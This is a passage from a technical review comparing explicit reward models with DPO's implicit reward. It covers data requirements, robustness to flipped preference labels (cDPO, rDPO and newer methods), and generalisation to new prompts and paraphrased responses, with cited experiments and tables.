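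A more common design keeps the network's own hidden features and trains only the scalar head. This leaves billions fewer weights to train, but a head with 4,096 weights can still memorise 200 pairs, so it needs a penalty on large weights or a smaller set of features. DPO has no close equivalent. Freezing everything except a policy's output layer still leaves 4,096 weights to train for every token, or about 131 million for a vocabulary of 32,000. Adapters can reduce this number, but the policy must still generate every token.

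A linear head underfits when the features don't contain what the user cares about, or when the preference is not linear in them. If one feature measures length, a linear head can score longer responses higher or lower, but it cannot score medium ones highest. The simulated users in the question-answering test had tastes at the ends of each scale, such as child-friendly or expert-level, which suits a linear model well. GPT-4o supplied the choices and the list of features, so the features may match these users better than real people. With enough data, a fully trained reward model can learn features that the frozen model lacks, and should outperform the linear head.

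### Borrowing comparisons from other users

Other personalisation methods need fewer comparisons from each new user because they learn from many earlier users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents each user's reward as a combination of factors shared across users, so a new user's answers only have to determine how those factors are weighted. With fewer than ten answers, this method ranked unseen responses 10% to 15% better than a single reward model for everyone, as measured by AUC-ROC. Training a separate reward model for each user did poorly with so few answers.

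Meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, follows the same logic. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains reward models on a summarisation dataset with 100 or 150 pairs per user, then adapts them to unseen users with 50 pairs each. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on more than a million synthetic preferences so that it can infer a user's reward from a few labelled preferences.

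These systems need few comparisons per person but very many in total. Their success is evidence that it helps to learn what users have in common from their pooled comparisons, which both reward models and direct preference fitting can do. It doesn't show which method works better for someone with 50 pairs and no related dataset.

### No measured crossover

None of these experiments has found a dataset size at which the better method changes. Shi and colleagues find that the reward model does better between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and Thonet and colleagues find that DPO matches the best standard reward-model method at 50 to 64 prompts. These results don't establish a crossover between those ranges, because the experiments used different models and data, and one measured ranking accuracy while the other judged generated text. The bounds of Nika and colleagues imply a crossover at 100,000 pairs,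 but that figure depends on constants that nobody has measured for a language model. To find a crossover, researchers would have to train both methods from the same checkpoint on nested subsets, from a few dozen pairs to tens of thousands, tune each method separately at every size, and compare the resulting policies as well as the rewards.

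## How each method fares with wrong labels

Wrong labels make a preference dataset behave like a smaller one. The size of this effect depends on how many labels are wrong, and that number is hard to measure. Researchers can count how often annotators disagree, but annotators can disagree without either of them being wrong.

### Disagreement and error

In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, people disagreed on 35% of pairs from fairly evenly matched systems and on 13% from unevenly matched ones. If every pair has one right answer and each person independently gets it wrong with probability q, two people disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Under those assumptions, 35% disagreement implies an error rate of 23%, and 13% implies 7%.

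The Bradley-Terry model also predicts 35% disagreement, without any mistakes, if every pair has a margin of 1.2. The same rate would arise if 77% of people preferred one response and 23% the other. A method should discount minority labels that are mistakes, but discounting those that are honest judgements exaggerates the majority's preference.

Published estimates of the error rate vary. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, cite earlier estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in open datasets are corrupted, and 20% to 30% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Any such figure depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, tried assumed flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on HH-RLHF and got the best results with 10%, the lowest rate they tried. However, the setting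 that trains best is only a loose guide to how many labels are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ambiguous pairs and apparently mislabelled pairs do different kinds of harm. They tracked a reward model's loss on each pair over several passes through the data. Some pairs kept a high loss and a low accuracy, which suggests that their labels contradict the rest of the dataset. On others, the loss fluctuated and the predictions stayed near chance. People also found it hard to tell apart the responses in many of these ambiguous pairs. The researchers then trained reward models on half-size subsets of the data, optimised a policy against each model, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the supervised fine-tuning targets.

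| Training pairs | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss half | 41% / 22% | 64% / 18% |
| Full dataset | 32% / 25% | 40% / 21% |
| Contradictory half | 20% / 30% | 34% / 20% |
| Ambiguous half | 25% / 47% | 23% / 18% |

On helpfulness, the ambiguous pairs did more damage than the contradictory ones. Reversing their labels would not fix them, because neither order is clearly right. The low-loss half did best, but a reward model had selected those pairs for being easy to learn, so the result doesn't show that all the discarded labels were wrong.

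### What random flips cost

Suppose that a share p of correct labels would favour one response, and that each label is reversed with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. The share of observed labels that favour it is then

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks every preference towards an even split by the factor 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 88% appears as 73%. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the weaker signal equally well.

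| Flip rate | Remaining signal | Labels needed | Correct labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | × 1.6 | 640 |
| 20% | 0.6 | × 2.8 | 360 |
| 30% | 0.4 | × 6.3 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.2 | × 25 | 40 |

Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same factor for their corrected version of DPO. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation, they showed that estimation error reduces reward by at most order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). The bound assumes the flip rate ε is known and the reference policy's responses cover the features well.

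The factor of 2.8 applies to nearly equal responses. The factor is larger for clear-cut pairs if the learner has to estimate the size of the margin and not only its sign. At a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the same precision takes 5.2 times as many labels, because a few wrong labels against a clearly better response look much like evidence that the two responses are closer in quality. The increase comes from the labels, so it is the same for an explicit reward model and for DPO.

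### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, builds the flip rate into the loss. If m is the margin in favour of the labelled response, a label with flip rate ε has the likelihood (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Taking the logarithm of each term separately, before averaging, gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood:

cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

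This loss uses a form of label smoothing. Since −log σ(−m) equals m − log σ(m), it equals the DPO loss plus εm. Its gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε, which falls to zero when the policy gives the label a probability of 1 − ε. At a flip rate of 20%, this happens at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. At larger margins, training reduces the margin.

cDPO's finite target limits how far the policy can memorise a single label, much as IPO's target does. But smoothing further shrinks a preference that flipped labels have already shrunk. For a pair with a true margin of 2 and unlimited labels, a fifth of them reversed, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 0.99 and cDPO at only 0.56. The ranking stays correct, and an engineer could lower beta to let the policy move further from its reference.

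### The correction in robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that would equal the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels once averaged over the random flips. Write L(m) for −log σ(m), and look for two numbers a and b such that a·L(m) + b·L(−m) has this property. A correct label, with probability 1 − ε, contributes the combination as written, and a flipped one contributes it with m and −m exchanged. Matching the coefficients gives

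(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0

Solving these equations produces the robust DPO (rDPO) loss:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, a is 4/3 and b is −1/3, and the loss simplifies to L(m) − m/3 by the same identity as before. rDPO therefore subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss, whereas cDPO adds one.

| Margin on the observed label | DPO loss | cDPO loss | rDPO loss |
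|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.82 | −1.32 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −3.33 |

With many labels on each pair, the correction works as intended. If ten labels split 7 to 3 and the flip rate is 20%, the best estimate of the true preference is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%. The rDPO loss is lowest at the corresponding margin of 1.61, while the ordinary DPO loss is lowest at 0.85.

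But if the labels split 9 to 1, the same formula gives a preference of 117%. No probability can match that, so the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows. The same happens with any pair that has only one label, where the gradient weight, σ(−m) + 1/3, always stays above 1/3.

### How an unbiased loss can favour memorising

The rDPO loss is unbiased when the margin is set independently of the label flips, but training a flexible policy on a small dataset fits its margins to the labels, including the wrong ones. We can compare three policies on a hypothetical dataset of 200 pairs with one label each, where exactly 40 labels are reversed.

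| Policy | rDPO loss on the noisy labels | DPO loss on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| No preference on any pair | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correct ranking, all margins 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Every observed label memorised, all margins 10 | −3.33 | 2.00 |

The noisy loss equals the clean loss for the first two policies, as the theory predicts. The third policy ranks 40 pairs wrongly with high confidence and has by far the lowest training loss.

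More data helps because the shared weights then can't fit each flipped label separately. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof also bounds the size of the weights, which stops margins from growing indefinitely. On a few hundred pairs, rDPO needs a similar limit in practice, such as early stopping or a penalty on large margins. Its loss is also noisier than DPO's. At a fixed margin m and a flip rate of 20%, the rDPO loss on one pair has a standard deviation of 0.67|m| due to random flips.

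In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was close to 1 for a positive review. After 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on correct labels also reached 0.99, so rDPO's correction can work very well in a short run on a simple task.

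### Recent experiments with flipped labels

Three newer methods account for some pairs being less reliable than others. Tests of these methods also show how DPO, cDPO and rDPO perform on larger or more varied tasks.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a logistic model to estimate each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, then reversed the pairs with the highest probabilities. Their method, FA-DPO, learns a flip model alongside the policy. Its loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], with a separate flip probability ε for each pair. This loss gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. With ε at 0.2 and a margin m of −4, the gradient weight is 0.05, compared with 0.98 in DPO.

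Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, and measured accuracy on unflipped held-out pairs. DPO's accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 59% at a flip rate of 20% and 52% at 40%. FA-DPO's accuracy at the same rates was 73%, 70% and 71%. With Llama-3.1-8B at 40% flips, DPO reached 65% and FA-DPO 79%. The test suited FA-DPO because a logistic model had produced the flips and FA-DPO fitted another logistic model to find them, although the researchers created some mismatch by restricting the fitted model's inputs to length.

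In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 safety comparisons, with some labels flipped at random. After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO mixes in the reversed label for the few pairs whose labels the policy contradicts most. It also softens the highest losses in each batch so that a few pairs cannot dominate an update.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels randomly flipped, using three seeds for each flip rate. Their method, RW-DPO, first fits ordinary DPO, then gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. Pairs whose labels match the policy's ranking keep a weight of 1, while those whose labels clearly contradict it get lower weights. A weight of 0 reverses the label in training. They used a reward model to compare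 each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%.

The table gives win rates with no added flips and with 30% added flips. Each experiment used its own judge and comparison, so only figures for the same model are comparable.

| Model and type of flip | Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | New method |
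|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, content-dependent | 0% | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 (FA-DPO) |
| Pythia-1B, content-dependent | 30% | 64.7 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 69.8 (FA-DPO) |
| Pythia-2.8B, random | 0% | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 59.9 (CompassDPO) |
| Pythia-2.8B, random | 30% | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 55.1 (CompassDPO) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, random | 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 52.8 (RW-DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, random | 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 55.1 (RW-DPO) |

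Neither of the older corrections, rDPO and cDPO, is reliable. In the Qwen runs with 30% of labels flipped, rDPO recovered about a third of the performance DPO lost, and cDPO made the loss worse, even though both had the true flip rate. In the Pythia-1B runs, where a single flip rate doesn't describe the label noise correctly, rDPO did worst of all the methods. Its accuracy also fell the furthest, to 48% with 40% of labels flipped, which is below chance.

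The new methods' leads don't come only from handling flipped labels. CompassDPO was almost 16 points ahead of DPO on the original labels. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered CompassDPO's win rate by 4.8 points and DPO's by 2.4, though CompassDPO's rate of unsafe responses rose less. Its lead on the original labels may come from correcting errors in them, but limiting the influence of extreme pairs could also help when every label is right.

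Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs when 30% of the labels were flipped. For RW-DPO, the share was about half. A rival method, PLC-DPO, mixes every label with its reversal by an amount that depends on the pair's margin. Only 30% of its correction fell on flipped pairs, which is what chance would give, yet its win rate was 54.0%, about the same as RW-DPO's. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't explain PLC-DPO's robustness, and may explain only part of RW-DPO's.

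None of these datasets is small. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, the 19,852 Qwen pairs with 30% of their labels flipped carry about as much signal as 3,200 correctly labeled pairs, but they cover nearly 20,000 comparisons. A policy trained on a few hundred pairs would have much less evidence about which labels are wrong.

### How well one label can reveal a flip

Even with access to the true margins, a learner often could not tell whether a label was wrong. Suppose a fifth of labels are flipped and a pair has a true margin of 2. If the pair's label goes against the margin, there is a 65% chance that it was flipped. In the other 35% of cases, the annotator really did prefer the lower-reward response, which happens some of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

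Luo and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. When flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the best possible test of one label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), where m is the true margin. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs, with one label each, requires margins of order log n. For 200 pairs, log n is 5.3. At that margin, annotators would disagree with the true ranking only about once in 200 labels.

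Real margins are smaller than that, and the learner has to estimate them from the same noisy labels. In the Qwen runs, RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At most half of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped. Luo and colleagues therefore chose settings that reduce the weight of suspect pairs without reversing their labels. Collecting a second label for the doubtful pairs would add information that reweighting can't provide.

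### Reward models trained on flipped labels

The same corrections apply to an explicit reward model, with its score difference in place of the implicit margin. Zhang and colleagues tested these corrections on reward models built from Llama 3 3B. They trained the models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and the curated dataset Skywork-Reward, and flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels. The table averages preference accuracy over test pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and over RewardBench, a separate benchmark used for all the models.

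| Reward-model training | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| With cDPO's smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| With rDPO's correction | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Collaborative reward modelling | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

Standard reward models lost almost five points when 20% of the labels were flipped and almost ten when 40% were. Smoothing and the rDPO correction each recovered about two points at 20%, but at 40% both did slightly worse than no correction. The damage varied greatly with the training data. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained on Skywork-Reward fell from 84% to 61% on RewardBench, while the one trained on HH-RLHF fell only from 67% to 64%.

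Zhang and colleagues propose collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those pairs. The remaining 20% or 30% of pairs go unused in that update. Before each pass, the method also sorts the data from large margins to small ones, so both models learn the clear cases first.

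Having two models filter data for each other helps because a model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. On HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped, a single model that filtered its own batches scored 67.6% on RewardBench, while the better of two models that filtered for each other scored 74.4%. A single model with the easy-to-hard ordering and no filter scored 71.5%, against 64.4% for standard training. The ordering therefore produced much of the gain, and self-filtering reduced that gain.

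Discarding a fifth of the pairs is a substantial loss when there are only 200, particularly if some of the high-loss pairs are correct but unusual. Filtering is not specific to reward models. Zhang and colleagues applied the same scheme to pairs of DPO policies, and its win rate averaged 76.3% over three tasks and three flip rates, compared with 71.6% for rDPO, the next best method.

### Whether a reward model averages out wrong labels

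A common argument for the two-stage method is that the reward model smooths out noisy labels before they reach the policy. The mechanism is sound. Suppose several pairs all compare a correct name with a wrong one, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. A reward model that applies one rule to all of them follows the majority, which is wrong about 10% of the time with three pairs and about 1% of the time with eleven. The second stage trains the policy on the reward model's scores, so a flipped label that the majority overrides doesn't reach the policy.

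Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this averaging. When 40% of the labels were flipped, 78% of the pairs with the highest losses under a standard reward model had flipped labels, compared with 40% in a random selection. This suggests that the model had not memorised most of the wrong labels.

Averaging out wrong labels requires shared weights and enough similar pairs, but not a scalar reward head. DPO also shares weights between pairs, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one. If rewards are simpler than policies, as Swamy and colleagues propose, a reward model may combine evidence across pairs more effectively than DPO. But a reward model flexible enough to fit every label will memorise the wrong ones and pass the errors on to the policy.

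Averaging also fails to remove systematic bias. Suppose the correct answer is the shorter one in half of all pairs, and annotators who favor longer answers mislabel 60% of those pairs and none of the others. The overall flip rate is only 30%, but when the correct answer is shorter, the wrong one gets 60% of the labels, no matter how many are collected. The rDPO correction makes this worse. With ε set to the overall rate of 30%, it lowers the correct answer's share from 40% to (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4, or 25%.

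Luo and colleagues describe the difference between random and feature-dependent label flips geometrically, for a preference that is linear in a set of features. When flips are random and the features are spread evenly in all directions, the flips shorten the vector of learned weights but leave its direction unchanged on average. Flips that depend on the features can change its direction. In their simulations, the learned direction was about 9 degrees from the true one when all labels were correct. With feature-dependent flips, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, DPO and rDPO were both about 34 degrees off, and RW-DPO, the best method, was 32 degrees off. Correcting such errors requires outside information, such as a trusted set of labels or knowledge of which feature misleads the annotators.

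Testing the smoothing claim directly requires training both kinds of method on the same flipped pairs. Xu, Liu and Luo and their colleagues tested only direct methods on flipped preferences, and Zhang and colleagues judged their PPO and DPO policies in separate comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues trained both kinds of method on the film-review data with 40% of the preferences flipped, but they did not compare the two kinds themselves.

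| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, rDPO correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Both methods did equally well on correct labels. When some labels were flipped and no correction was used, the two-stage method had the lower mean reward, the opposite of what the smoothing claim predicts. It had the higher mean reward only with the smoothed loss.

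This is weak evidence against the claim. Chowdhury and colleagues report standard deviations across individual reviews, which don't show how much the means would change if the training were repeated. DPO's mean reward was 0.72 after 400 steps, below PPO's final figure, before it rose to 0.88. The two methods also had different amounts of policy training. Judging whether a review is positive is much easier than judging most responses, and the labels were flipped at random, which averaging should handle better than other kinds of noise.

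## Whether learned rewards carry over to new prompts and reworded responses

Even with correct labels, a learned reward can fail on prompts and responses unlike those in its training data. A reward model has to score such text as the policy changes during training, and a DPO policy has to handle it when answering prompts that the preference pairs didn't cover.

Researchers call it a distribution shift when a reward is applied to prompts or responses that differ from those it was trained on. Most experiments on this shift fit an explicit and an implicit reward to the same fixed pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, then compare how accurately each ranks new pairs. These experiments leave out sampling and the policy optimiser, so any gap in accuracy comes from the form of the reward or from the training settings.

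### A gap that appears on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison of how well explicit reward models and DPO policies generalize. They trained one of each for every pairing of three open models with three preference datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and votes from Chatbot Arena), and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then tested both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries of Reddit posts and answers that people or models had researched on the web.

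The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so neither had an advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Under distribution shift, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last two columns are averages over the five other datasets.

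| Model | Training data | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
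| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

The explicit reward did better on the other datasets in all nine rows, even where the implicit reward had been ahead on familiar pairs. But moving to other datasets affected scores more than the choice of reward did. On average, the explicit reward fell from 76.6% to 66.3% and the implicit reward from 76.7% to 63.5%.

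The explicit reward's lead was also less consistent across individual test sets. For Gemma-2B, it did better in 11 of 15 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets. After training on HH-RLHF, it led by about 5 points on both Arena and Nectar, a set of chat answers ranked by GPT-4. After training on Arena, the implicit reward led by about a point on Nectar and UltraFeedback, and by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench. After training on either of the other datasets, the implicit reward trailed by 6 to 7 points on RewardBench.

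### Changing the prompts or the responses

A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses. Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two changes, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with preference labels from the same group of annotators. To change the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its held-out prompts, with new responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's procedure.

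The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. But the news test doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts, because summaries of news articles also differ in wording from summaries of Reddit posts. The test with new responses better isolates the effect of changing the responses, and it resembles how responses shift when the policy changes during training.

They tested whether the accuracy gap affects policies by using each reward to label fresh samples. Starting from a DPO policy trained on UltraFeedback, they ran online DPO in rounds on a new set of prompts, with eight responses per prompt. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.09% to 13.86% with labels from the explicit reward, and to 11.13% with labels from the implicit reward.

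Both runs used the DPO loss and on-policy data, so the 2.7-point difference is good evidence that the form of the reward affects the final policy. But the result comes from one small model, and the published win rates include no measure of variation between seeds.

### Differences in the training settings

Lin and colleagues trained the explicit reward models for one pass over the data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They trained the DPO policies for two passes at 1 × 10⁻⁶, with beta at 0.03. They chose these settings by searching for the best held-out accuracy on UltraFeedback with the two Gemma models, then used the same settings everywhere else.

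Tuning each method separately is fairer than using the same settings for both, but it could also help explain the gap. The second pass may have helped DPO on familiar pairs while making it memorise details that don't carry over. In the search with Gemma-7B, DPO's accuracy on familiar pairs ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% depending on the settings, a spread almost as wide as the average gap under shift. These runs don't show how the same settings would have ranked on unfamiliar data.

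DPO's reward differs from an explicit one in that it sums scores over tokens and subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. To separate these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a reward that also sums scores over tokens but uses no reference policy. On held-out summaries, it was more accurate than DPO's reward but less accurate than the explicit one, so the reference policy accounts for only part of the accuracy gap there.

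### How training on one pair changes other rewards

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to how training on a single pair changes each reward. They first mathematically analyzed a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. The vector h(x, y) contains the features that the network computes from prompt x and response y. For the explicit reward, only the weights of the scalar head change.

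Suppose training takes one step on a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. The explicit reward of some other response ȳ, to a prompt x̄, then changes by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient weight, σ(−margin). The reward of ȳ rises if its features are more like those of the chosen response than those of the rejected one. Its wording matters only through these features. Since language models tend to give similar features to text with similar meanings, a label in favour of "yes" can also raise the reward of "certainly".

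For the implicit reward, the part that changes is the policy's output layer. The update now involves every position k in the new response and every position l in the training responses:

Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ η g β² · [ Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁺) · h(x̄, ȳ before k) · h(x, y⁺ before l) − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁻) · h(x̄, ȳ before k) · h(x, y⁻ before l) ]

Each term still measures how similar two sets of features are, but it also has a coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves:

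ρₖₗ(y⁺) = 1[ȳₖ = y⁺ₗ] − π(ȳₖ | x, y⁺ before l) − π(y⁺ₗ | x̄, ȳ before k) + Σᵥ π(v | x̄, ȳ before k) · π(v | x, y⁺ before l)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The next two subtract the probability that each token would have had in the other's place. The last term sums over the vocabulary and is large when the model makes similar predictions in both places. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it is likely to be negative if either could easily have replaced the other, which is often true of synonyms.

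In a small example of the effect, a prompt has four possible one-word responses, "yes" and "sure" with probability 0.4 each, and "no" and "never" with probability 0.1 each. One training pair has "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. The table leaves out the positive factor that all the changes share.

| Response | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Change in implicit reward |
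|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.54 | −0.16 | +0.7 |
| sure | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.3 |
| no | −0.16 | 1.14 | −1.3 |
| never | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.3 |

The reward for "sure" falls exactly as much as the reward for "never", even though "sure" means the same as "yes". The policy has learned to prefer "yes" to "no", but not "sure" to "never". The output layer has separate weights for each token, and this pair changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". The other two words lose reward only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

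### A theorem for words that training never used

Razin and colleagues extended this calculation to a whole training run in their Theorem 2. The theorem assumes that the features are fixed, every response is a single token, both rewards can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test responses must also be tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

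Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training set perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The weights for the unseen tokens never change, so every test margin remains zero, no matter how informative the features are.

During training, the direction of the explicit reward's weights approaches that of the smallest weights that rank every training pair correctly with a margin of at least 1. After enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every test pair that those smallest weights rank correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the features. If "sure" and "never" have features unrelated to those of "yes" and "no", the theorem doesn't guarantee that the explicit reward will do better than chance.

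The assumptions are very restrictive. Real responses contain many tokens, and most of the words in a new response will have appeared in the training data. Training also normally updates the whole network, so a label about "yes" can alter the features that determine the probability of "sure". Razin and colleagues say that updating the whole network adds terms to their equations that are hard to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture. They rely on experiments to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

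The theorem is about new responses, and generalising to new prompts can be easier. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts when the responses are the same as in training.

### A test with reworded answers

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction while training the whole network. They asked models whether they agreed with statements from a dataset about personality. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained on 80 prompts, using four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested on reworded responses such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

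| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | New | 1 | 0.019 |

Both rewards remained accurate on new prompts, but the implicit reward failed on reworded responses. Its accuracy there was far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had led it to score the disagreeing paraphrases higher. Other learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

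Some of this reversal may be due to the choice of sentences. The reworded responses that agree begin with "My", as do two of the rejected training responses. Training lowers the probability of starting an answer with "My", which would count against these paraphrases. The theory does predict this reliance on wording, but with only two paraphrases on each side, one unlucky overlap can affect every test pair. The result proves that the failure can happen but provides little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary text.

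### Chat and maths pairs

Razin and colleagues also ran larger experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. They trained both kinds of reward with the same learning rate for five passes over the data. Both kinds reached nearly the same training loss and over 99% accuracy on their training pairs, so underfitting can't explain a gap between them.

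The test sets fall into three groups. The first contains unseen pairs from the training dataset. The second keeps the subject but changes the wording, which Razin and colleagues call a token-level shift. For UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For maths, they used the maths pairs in RewardBench. The third group changes the subject, from chat to maths and code or from maths to chat and code. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

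| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

These training sets are small. In the first row, with 2,000 chat pairs, the explicit reward was more than ten points better on familiar data. Lin and colleagues found a gap of under three points with far more UltraFeedback pairs. Together with the GPT-2 experiment by Shi and colleagues, this suggests that an explicit reward needs fewer comparisons. But the models and the number of training passes also differed, so dataset size may not explain all of the change in the gap.

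The maths results are the clearest evidence that the implicit reward depends on wording. Both rewards were about 97% accurate on RewardMATH's own test pairs. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit reward kept its accuracy, but the implicit one was close to guessing. An implicit reward trained on chat did better on those RewardBench pairs than the one trained on maths, scoring 73.7%.

The chat results are harder to interpret. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 10.7 points but the implicit reward's by only 3. The explicit reward was still more accurate in every case, mainly because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

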